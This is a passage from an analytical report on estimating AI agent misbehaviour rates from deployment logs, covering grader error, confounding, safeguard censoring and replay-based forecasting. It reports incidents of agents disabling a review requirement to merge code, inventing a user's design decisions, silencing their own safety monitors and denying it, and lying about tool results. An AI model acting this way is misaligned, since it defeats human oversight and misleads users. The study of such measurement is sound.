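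In one severe case, a project required a reviewer's approval before new code could be merged into the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its code, and switched the requirement back on. The code then went live automatically. In another, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved them all as the user's choices, in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

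The developers in the two sources had different projects and working habits, which could explain much of the gap between the sources. Monitor evasion, for instance, can occur only in sessions that have tests or reviews to evade, and many have neither. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about code review. Excluding those cases would lower the severe rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. A careful user who sets many rules can therefore record more violations than a user who sets none. The rate among sessions with a review requirement would be easier to interpret than the rate among all sessions.

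The concentration in one user also makes the result less precise than it looks. If all 4,990 SWE-chat sessions graded for monitor evasion were independent, the 95% interval around 1.9% would run from about 1.5% to 2.3%. The real uncertainty is larger because one person's habits can move the figure by nearly a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.6 handled nearly four-fifths of these sessions, so the rate mostly describes that model as used by one group of early adopters. Transluce warns against comparing the models because each did different work.

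The severe rate may well be too low, because the grader was instructed to treat unclear cases as not severe and Transluce found it hard to detect agents that misled users by omission. On the other hand, some users may not have minded what the agents did. One agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main version while its user kept asking it to commit more changes.

### Case reports from inside OpenAI

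OpenAI monitors the agents that its own staff use, some of which have wide access to its computers and internal systems. It describes this mainly as a way to learn what kinds of misbehaviour emerge during real work, how models interpret instructions, and which safeguards need strengthening. It also notes two limits, which apply to any company in its position. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the agent would have done next. The misbehaviour rate in such a system therefore depends on both the model and its safeguards.

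In October 2026 OpenAI published reports on two agents that had weakened their own monitoring during ordinary programming work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that a researcher had told one agent not to post in the company's chat app, and that the agent eventually took this to cover automatic safety alerts and stopped them from reaching anyone. The other agent removed a monitor while copying software and denied it when the user asked. The incidents took place three days apart, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

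A case report like this doesn't give the total number of tasks, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. If OpenAI's agents completed 1,000 tasks that week, two incidents would be a rate of 0.2%, and if they completed a million, it would be 0.0002%. The reports prove that the behaviour can happen and give engineers something specific to fix, but they can't show whether it is common or becoming more common.

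The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how closely a company monitors them and how much it publishes. A company that improves its monitoring may publish more incidents even as its agents misbehave less. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, OpenAI believes that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

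These incidents also expose a weakness in misbehaviour rates that rely on monitoring. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent started new software with monitoring turned off. Help Net Security notes that the agent itself was still monitored, but the software it launched was not. The logs would omit any misbehaviour in that software, so a rate calculated from them would be too low. This gap is worse than most gaps in data because the misbehaviour itself causes it.

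### How grading errors distort a rare rate

When misbehaviour is rare, even a grader with a low error rate can greatly overstate it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of sessions, and a grader catches every real case but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it flags all 100 real cases and about 500 of the 99,900 clean sessions. The measured rate is then about 0.6%, six times the true rate, and about five out of six flags are false.

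In general, the share of sessions that a grader flags is

q = s·r + f·(1 − r)

where r is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the grader catches, and f is the share of clean sessions that it flags by mistake. When r is much smaller than f, the second term dominates, and the reported rate says more about the grader than about the model. If a new release cut the true rate by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the reported rate would fall only from 0.60% to 0.55%. Few people would notice.

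Rearranging the formula gives a correction, r = (q − f) / (s − f), which recovers the true 0.1% if the researchers know s and f exactly, but they rarely do. If they believe that f is 0.4% when it is really 0.5%, the corrected rate is 0.2%, twice the true rate. If they believe it is 0.6%, the corrected rate is zero. Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 clean sessions labelled by hand, far more than most teams can label.

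It takes less work to have people read everything the grader flags. With 600 flags, this is manageable and removes the false flags, but it doesn't find real cases that the grader missed. If the grader had caught only 80 of the 100 real cases, the other 20 would be among more than 99,000 unflagged sessions, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would probably find none.

Testing a grader is also hard because few labelled examples exist. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that researchers had no public collection of realistic agent sessions with known misbehaviour, which limited their ability to measure how accurate their monitors were. It released 10,919 transcripts to help address this.

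Test sets of this kind usually contain far more misbehaviour than real traffic does, since otherwise they would have to be enormous. Sheahan tested graders on a set that deliberately over-represented problematic behaviour, and found that newer models flagged it more accurately and judged its severity more like human experts. This is good evidence about which grader is better, but the share of flags that are correct will be lower in real traffic. The grader in the example above would be right about 99.5% of its flags in a test set where half the sessions contained misbehaviour, and about 17% in real traffic.

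Transluce does not publish an error rate for its finished grader, but false flags for severe monitor evasion must be very rare in its own staff's sessions. The severe rate there rounds to 0.0%, which means the grader flagged at most one of the 3,671 sessions, rightly or wrongly. False flags could be more common in SWE-chat, where projects with elaborate review rules give a grader more chances to report a violation that didn't happen. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of clean SWE-chat sessions as severe and missed no real cases, the true rate would be about 1.4% instead of 1.9%.

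### What a clean record rules out

A developer may find no misbehaviour at all in its sample, which does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the rate after no events in n independent cases, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

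A clean record of 100,000 cases therefore rules out rates above about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. A product with a million sessions a day and a rate just under that bound would still have about 30 incidents a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need three million clean cases. The same calculation applies to checks on the grader. A team that reads 100 clean sessions and sees no false flags has shown only that the grader's false-positive rate is below about 3%, which is higher than the severe rates in SWE-chat.

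The bound assumes that the grader misses nothing. If it catches only half of the real cases, the bound doubles, to 0.006% for 100,000 sessions. It also assumes independence, which real traffic lacks because the same people return with similar work. Suppose 1,000 users supplied 100 sessions each. If every session from a given user would turn out the same way, the developer has only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound is 0.3%. Real traffic usually falls somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

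n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same user. With a modest correlation of 0.05, the 100,000 sessions are worth about 16,800, and the bound rises to roughly 0.018%, six times the simple figure.

Sessions without misbehaviour, however many there are, don't establish how a system will behave under conditions that were absent from them. For example, an agent's record from when it could only read files gives no upper bound on how often it will misbehave once it can delete them.

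### What observation adds to experiments

In Transluce's sessions, agents worked on real codebases for people who were waiting for the results, so the agents had little reason to treat the sessions as a test. Observational data also show how common each type of request is, which the experiments could not measure.

Observation can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Few test designers would think to break the tool for asking questions and see whether the agent invents the user's answers. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for a small spreadsheet program to delete certain data, but the wording was ambiguous about whether to clear cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and offered no backup, and the user then reported that all the data was gone. The code might have looked fine to a grader who saw only the request and the answer, but the user's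 reaction exposed the mistake.

The other advantage is scale. Sheahan's graders assessed millions of conversations in multiple languages. A failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would probably not appear in a test with a few thousand prompts.

A misbehaviour rate for one model does not by itself show what effect its safety training had. Neither the SWE-chat logs nor Gupta and colleagues' tool tests include a model without its safety training for comparison. Better grading and more sessions would make the 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion more precise, but would not provide that comparison.

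The missing rate cannot come from the same records because only one system answered each prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* data page. Researchers need to compare it with a second model. They can replay recorded work through that model, as OpenAI did in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. They can also look for existing records of another model doing similar work, which is cheaper but risks confounding.

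## How deployment choices bias observational comparisons

Logs often cover several models, which makes it easy to compare the models' misbehaviour rates. But users, developers and operators chose which model handled each case, and whatever guided their choices may also affect how often misbehaviour occurs. This confounding can make a safer model look worse than a less safe one.

### Confounding as a causal graph

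In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, draw such a graph for records of language model use. Arrows lead from the choice of model to the text it writes, and from the text to a score, such as a user's rating or a mark for misbehaviour. In the graph, an unrecorded fact about the user, such as their level of skill, also affects both the choice of model and the score.

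A model's score depends partly on the text it writes, and this is the effect researchers want to measure. But users also differ between models, which produces a difference in scores even when both models would have written exactly the same text. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of coding assistants, where the difficulty of a project may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the code works. If developers save the better assistant for difficult projects, its record will contain more failures. Collecting more sessions gives a more precise estimate of the total difference but doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the users.

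### How a safer model can look worse

Take two invented models, S and B, that a company uses both for chat and for agent tasks.

| Model | Misbehaviour in chat | Misbehaviour in agent tasks | Share of its work that is agent tasks | Raw rate | Rate at an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.1% | 2% | 80% | 1.62% | 1.05% |
| B | 0.2% | 4% | 10% | 0.58% | 2.1% |

S misbehaves half as often as B in both settings, but agent tasks make up 80% of its work and only 10% of B's. Its raw rate is therefore 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 1.62%, while B's is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.58%. Someone who compared only the raw rates would conclude that S was nearly three times as bad. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because both models misbehave more often on agent tasks and S does proportionally more of them. A sensible company could produce this pattern by giving its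 riskiest work to its safest model, just as a drug can appear to kill people when doctors reserve it for their sickest patients.

The bias instead favours the trained model when operators keep it only where it has already behaved well. Suppose a company runs an agent in ten departments using an old version of a model without safety training. The agent misbehaves in 2% of tasks in five departments and 10% in the other five, averaging 6%. The trained version lowers the rate by one percentage point everywhere, to 1% and 9%. The company tries it in all ten departments and keeps it only in the five where it does best. Later logs show a rate of 1%, compared with 6% for the old version across all ten, so training appears to lower the rate by five percentage points instead of the actual one.

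Luck can add to this bias. If the trials were short, some departments passed only because nothing happened to go wrong, and an estimate that includes the trial sessions counts that luck as good behaviour. This is a serious problem for a study of transfer, because the settings where the training failed are the most likely to be missing from the record.

### Who decides where a model runs

ChatGPT and Claude both let people choose a model, and people differ in what they want from a model. In Transluce's study of coding agents, for example, different models did different kinds of work. Preferences can also affect the score directly. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries more favourably than another reader would.

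Companies also override these choices. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the person had selected. It said its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing the system (quoted in Willison, 2025). It switches models temporarily, for individual messages, so a single conversation can contain answers from two models. A researcher who assigns the whole conversation to the model the user picked will attribute some answers to the wrong model.

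Anthropic moves some risky requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If they flag a request as potentially dangerous hacking work, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. Some biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model unless the user switches back.

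These rules move conversations that a classifier has marked as risky from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could therefore show more misbehaviour even if both models would have given identical answers to the same conversations. OpenAI's routing has a different effect because it sends difficult conversations to models that it considers safer. A researcher who doesn't know a company's routing rules can't tell the direction of the bias.

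The deployment setting also affects how often Anthropic's classifiers intervene. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent that reads hundreds of web pages gives them far more to flag than a short chat does. As a result, a smaller share of agent sessions than of chats may stay with Opus 5, and those that stay will be the ones in which the classifiers flagged nothing.

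Logs don't always make it easy to find where one model replaced another in a conversation. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a marker in the response shows where the switch happened. For about an hour afterwards, the system may send later turns straight to the replacement. Those turns carry no marker because no model declined them, although other fields still name the model that answered. With Claude Fable 5, users were not told at first when some safeguards had changed an answer. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the switches visible in June 2026. Anyone studying conversations collected before then could have mistaken a safeguard's effect for the model's behaviour.

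When access is restricted, different people use different models. Anthropic runs verification programmes for organisations that do legitimate security or life-science research. Organisations in its security programme that already use Opus 4.8 can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on security work. Records of that less restricted version therefore come from vetted customers, who probably make fewer malicious requests than the public would. A low misbehaviour rate in those records would be weak evidence that wider access is safe.

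Differences in monitoring can distort a comparison even when the models behave alike. Suppose a company monitors the agents that its own staff use, as OpenAI does, and catches 90% of their misbehaviour, compared with 30% in an ordinary product. If the true rate is 1% in both, the recorded rates are 0.9% and 0.3%. A new model that runs only inside the company will then appear to misbehave three times as often as the model in the product.

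### Sessions that the logs leave out

Selection bias arises when the sessions in a study differ from those its conclusion is meant to cover. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff; the API, through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own products; and the coding agent Codex. It also excluded OpenAI employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

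Privacy and technical limits explain several of these exclusions, and Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the traffic that remained. The missing traffic matters a great deal for a study of transfer because developers use the API to connect models to new tools and software, and Codex edits real code. The study's main results therefore describe ordinary chats much better than they describe the settings where transfer is most in doubt.

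Selection is a separate problem from confounding. If OpenAI had randomly assigned a model to each of those conversations, the comparison would not have been confounded, but it would still have excluded Enterprise and API users. A log of every session avoids the selection problem but can still be badly confounded.

Choosing test cases by how a model behaved on them can also bias a comparison between two models. OpenAI built its tests for mental health conversations around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 92% of more than 1,000 such conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version.

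On a test built from an older model's failures, unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction for challenging mental health conversations. The older model had little chance of doing well on a test built this way, and some of its failures would have disappeared on a second run anyway. The two figures come from different cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure this bias.

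### Misbehaviour that safeguards cut short

An outcome is censored when the log contains the case but doesn't show what would have happened without intervention. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a response before it starts, which leaves a request with no answer in the log. They can also stop a response partway through. If another model then takes over, the developer receives what the original model had written only if the response was streamed (sent piece by piece).

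Whether blocked requests bias a comparison depends on what the comparison is meant to estimate. If the aim is to measure how often the whole product causes harm, a blocked request can count as a success. But testing whether safety training made the model behave well requires the model's own responses, and these are missing for blocked requests, which are probably the cases where the model was most likely to misbehave. A model with no safety training could have a clean record if a good enough classifier blocked the harmful requests.

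Refusals in deployment data can come from the model itself or from a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that both appear in the response as "refusal", and that developers need a separate category field to see which classifier intervened. A researcher who attributes every refusal to training will wrongly count the classifiers' blocks as effects of training.

This problem arose earlier in medicine. Hospitals use prognostic models to estimate which patients will fall seriously ill, so that doctors can treat them in time. If the treatment works, the predicted illness doesn't occur, and the prediction looks wrong. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that a model will appear to degrade faster the more it and the treatment improve patients' outcomes. They add that refitting the model to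 the new data may not be the best response. The refitted model would assign a low risk to patients like those it had helped to save, even though they would be in danger without treatment.

Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 patients, of whom 60 would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat them and only 20 fall ill. The alerts now seem to be right 20% of the time, although the true figure is still 60%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which treatment became more common while the model's true accuracy stayed constant. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value, and the observed share of illnesses the model caught was about 40% below its true value.

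A company could make the same mistake with a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. If the company looked only at the harm that occurred while the classifier was running, it would find almost none and might decide that the classifier was unnecessary.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds back the illnesses that treatment prevented, which requires a separate, reliable estimate of how well the treatment works. They also show that the observed rate of illness among patients for whom the model raised no alert needs no correction, provided that alerts are the only way the model affects doctors. By the same reasoning, a log can show how a language model behaves on requests where its safeguards did not intervene, but not how it would have behaved on the other requests without intervention.

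Predictions can also bring about the outcome they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital has a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, but doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, and the patient dies without it. When the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the model predicts even lower survival for similar patients. Similarly, an AI company that keeps a model out of agent work because it expects misbehaviour never collects the evidence from that work that might show the expectation was wrong.

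### Adjusting for the mix of cases

The simplest remedy for confounding is standardisation. Researchers calculate each model's misbehaviour rate separately for each kind of case and then average those rates with the same weights for both models:

standardised rate of model *a* = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(a)

where rₖ(a) is the rate of model *a* in cases of kind k and wₖ is that kind's share of the chosen mix. The equal mix in the table above gives 1.05% for S and 2.1% for B. With B's own mix of work, the rates would be 0.29% and 0.58%, and with S's they would be 1.62% and 3.24%. S comes out twice as safe every time, but the difference in percentage points varies more than fivefold, so a study should state which mix it used and why.

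Inverse-probability weighting reaches a similar result by a different calculation. It gives each case a weight of 1 divided by the probability that its model would receive a case of that kind, so that cases rare for a model count for more:

weighted rate of model *a* = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ / P(a | xᵢ)

The sum covers the cases that model *a* handled, and n is the total number of cases across all models. Yᵢ is 1 if the model misbehaved in case i and 0 otherwise. P(a | xᵢ) is the probability that a case of kind xᵢ went to model *a*.

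Suppose S and B each handled 10,000 sessions. B handled 1,000 of the 9,000 agent sessions, so each of those 1,000 has a weight of 9. B's 40 incidents in agent sessions count as 360, and its 18 chat incidents, weighted by 11/9, count as 22. Its weighted rate is 382 out of 20,000, or 1.91%. The same calculation gives 0.96% for S. These rates differ slightly from those at an equal mix because 45% of the combined sessions were agent tasks. Large weights also make the estimate less stable. One more incident in B's agent sessions would raise its weighted rate by 0.045 points but its raw rate by only 0.01 points.

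Weighting works well if a router records its probability of choosing each model. Otherwise researchers have to estimate those probabilities from the logs, and errors in their estimates affect the result.

Both methods assume that the kinds of case capture everything that affects both the choice of model and misbehaviour. Dividing sessions into chat and agent tasks is not enough if operators give S the agent tasks that involve payments and B the ones that only read files. Researchers also shouldn't adjust for anything the model influenced. For example, if a model's refusals tend to end conversations early, comparing only long conversations would exclude many of its refusals.

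Confounding is easier to adjust for in studies of language models than in studies of patients. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that the output of a model without memory depends only on its input and its own randomness. If a log contained the complete input, researchers could adjust for that alone, because no hidden fact about the user could otherwise affect what the model wrote.

Real logs may omit the system prompt, an attached file or the state of a database. Most long inputs are unique, so no two models will have received the same one, and researchers have to group inputs that seem similar. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the model has already written, so Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their analysis to single exchanges, which excludes most agent work.

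Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning for data of this kind. One model predicts from the text which system would have received a request, another predicts the outcome, and the researchers estimate the effect from what the two predictions leave unexplained. This method can handle far more detail than a table of case types, but it can't adjust for anything missing from the log. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for studies of routing.

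### Comparing before and after a release

When a company replaces one model with another for everyone, users no longer choose between them. Comparing misbehaviour in the weeks before and after the release therefore avoids much of the confounding from user choice, but this comparison is reliable only if nothing else affecting misbehaviour changed at about the same time.

Training is often not the only thing that changes between deployments. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that undesirable responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% for mental health and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI had also begun testing its routing system in September, between the two versions. It says the reduction for self-harm accompanied both the improved model and additional safeguards. The conversations may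 well have become safer, but the figures don't show how much of the change came from training.

Routing alone can make a model appear to improve. Suppose a default model misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of sensitive ones, and sensitive conversations make up 1% of the total. Its overall rate is about 0.15%. If a router sends all the sensitive conversations elsewhere, the default model's rate falls by a third, to 0.1%, without any retraining.

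Misbehaviour rates also change while a model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour and compared how much each rate varied within a deployment with how much it changed between adjacent deployments. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments, but above the 75th percentile, changes between deployments were larger. A typical change after a release could therefore be ordinary fluctuation, but a very large one is harder to explain that way.

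OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, which Williams and colleagues say confounds the analysis behind these figures. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore reflect deliberate changes by OpenAI. This makes it hard to treat a deployment as one fixed condition, because a new system prompt changes the setting even when the model's name stays the same.

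Researchers can improve a before-and-after comparison by subtracting the change in the rate at a similar product that kept the old model over the same period. This removes the effect of shared influences, such as the start of the school year. The method assumes that the two products' rates would have changed by the same amount if neither had received a new model, which is less likely the more their users differ.

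### Negative controls and bounds

A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference if the study has dealt with confounding. The user's first message is a good one because the user writes it before the model replies. If 3% of first messages to B ask for something harmful and 1% of those to S do, the two models have different users, and any comparison of their misbehaviour needs to adjust for that. Researchers can also choose a date in the middle of a deployment, when no release happened, and measure the change in misbehaviour across it. If that change is as large as the one at the real release, the change at the real release is weak evidence that the new model behaves differently.

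A negative control can detect confounding only from hidden factors that affect both the control and the outcome, so passing the test doesn't rule confounding out. For example, users might open with the same requests to two models but give one of them access to much more sensitive data.

When researchers suspect a hidden factor that they can't measure, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. Frauen and colleagues suggest this approach, known as sensitivity analysis, for cases in which the usual assumptions are doubtful. After adjustment, B misbehaves twice as often as S. Suppose some unrecorded feature of a session triples the chance of misbehaviour with either model. If the models were equally safe, the feature would create a ratio of

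(1 + 2p_B) / (1 + 2p_S)

where p_B and p_S are the shares of each model's sessions that have it. A ratio of 2 would require the feature in at least half of B's sessions, and in none of S's if it was exactly half. People who know the product can judge whether so large an imbalance is believable. The conclusion depends on the assumed strength of the feature, and one that multiplied misbehaviour by ten would need to be present in only a ninth of B's sessions.

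When outcomes are censored, researchers can often put limits on the misbehaviour rate without assuming anything about the blocked cases. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and the model misbehaves in 495 of the rest. Its rate without the safeguard would be about 0.5% if it would have behaved well in every blocked session, and about 1.5% if it would have misbehaved in all of them. Limits this wide may still be enough to answer a practical question, such as whether the rate could exceed 2%.

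### Why overlap usually fails

None of these remedies can make up for missing records. They require overlap, meaning that every model in the comparison was used in every kind of case being compared. In symbols, P(*a* | *x*) > 0 for every model *a* and every kind of case *x*.

Suppose B had never run as an agent. Standardisation would have no agent rate for B to average, and weighting would involve dividing by zero. B's rate at an equal mix of chat and agent tasks could be anything from 0.1%, if it never misbehaved as an agent, to 50.1%, if it always did. A statistical model could estimate the missing rate from B's behaviour in chat, but it would have to assume how that behaviour transfers to agent tasks, which is what a study of transfer is supposed to investigate.

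For safety training, overlap usually fails completely. Developers almost never give the public a version of the model without that training, so that version has zero probability of handling a case in any setting. Because the training happens before release, there is also no earlier period of use for comparison, and no negative control can show how the untrained version would have behaved. If the trained model misbehaves in 2% of agent tasks, the untrained one could misbehave in anywhere from none to all of them. The logs alone are therefore compatible with the training having raised the misbehaviour rate by up to 2 percentage points or lowered it by up to 98.

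Logs contain other pairs of models, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of safety training. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, for example, have both had safety training, and they also differ in ability. Successive versions of one model are more similar. Comparing the August and October versions of GPT-5 could in principle show the effect of the additional training between them, if researchers could account for everything else that changed. It would not show the effect of safety training as a whole.

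Some people remove the tendency to refuse from open-weight models and publish the modified versions. Logs of their use would be a rough substitute for data on a model without safety training, though removing refusals may not undo the rest of that training. The users would also be a poor comparison group, because many of them chose such a model to get answers that other models refuse to give.

Companies could better account for confounding between released models by logging which model wrote each message, why a router chose it, and which safeguard intervened. But in the setup that Jin and Syrgkanis analyse, even an unlimited number of logged sessions can't identify a model's effect without some randomised cases. Measuring the effect of safety training also requires running a version of the model without that training. A developer can do this without exposing users to that version by replaying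 logged conversations.

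## Replaying logged conversations through a new model

In deployment simulation, researchers take conversations that people have had with a released model, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested whether misbehaviour in these replies predicts how often the new model will misbehave once people use it.

### How a simulation works

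Call the released model Y and the new one X. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. What remains is the prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
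4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate when X replies to prefixes from Y, and r(X) for the rate in X's real use. They forecast that the two rates will be equal.

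Freezing the graders before the check stops a developer from adjusting them to make the forecast look accurate. But an accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same false flags can inflate both the predicted and observed rates.

### What replaying removes and what it leaves

The method combines observation with experiment, because users decided what the prefixes contain and researchers choose which model answers them. Two models that reply to the same prefixes get the same mix of easy and risky requests, so their results won't differ just because operators gave one of them more agent work or a router sent it the sensitive conversations.

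The choice of prefixes can still bias the result, because they come from people who used Y in products whose logs the researchers could use. The main study included no API or Codex traffic.

Y also wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. Suppose Y refused a dangerous request and the user gave up. X might have agreed to it. The simulation can show that first harmful reply, but not how X would have handled the user's next request, because the user never made one.

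### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before replying. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered disallowed content, such as hate. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation.

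For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the results, although the model was already in use.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The other, the previous-rate baseline, assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

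The simulation usually predicted correctly whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any model and so could not predict a change. Those errors count, because a test that always returns zero gives no warning, but without extremism the simulation's lead is smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Only 4 of the 13 cases came from the blinded GPT-5.4 study.

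Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't show that the simulation adds much, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates, for example, ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. From the published figures for that model, the correlation with actual rates can be calculated as about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

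OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
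|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The baseline could not have predicted this because it assumes that the previous rate will continue. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and the rate rose instead. Its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

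To test the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each one by

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded after release, and K is the number flagged. The loss is smallest when p equals K/N. They had predicted that the simulation's average loss over the 20 categories would be lower than that of the previous-rate baseline. It was slightly higher, and the test gave no support for the prediction (p = 0.66).

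Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The simulation was better than the baseline, which predicts no change, in 11 of the 20 categories. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly due to how the categories were grouped, because the baseline will do badly on categories chosen for having changed. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

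The simulation had a lower average loss than the Challenging Prompts baseline (p = 0.047). The p-value had been 0.006 before the team corrected a mistake in how it had calculated that baseline, which it found after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as confirmation. They also found a copying error that had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. Both mistakes had favoured their own method, and publishing them makes the rest of the study more believable.

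### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit in step 3 is meant to catch problems that have no grader yet. Williams and colleagues applied it to past releases and report that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and an audit of real conversations found none. The threshold comes from a calculation like the rule of three. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would appear an average of 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 5%.

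The calculation assumes that the audit detects every problem that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this is the discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so it may have been easier to find than most problems.

### Where the errors came from

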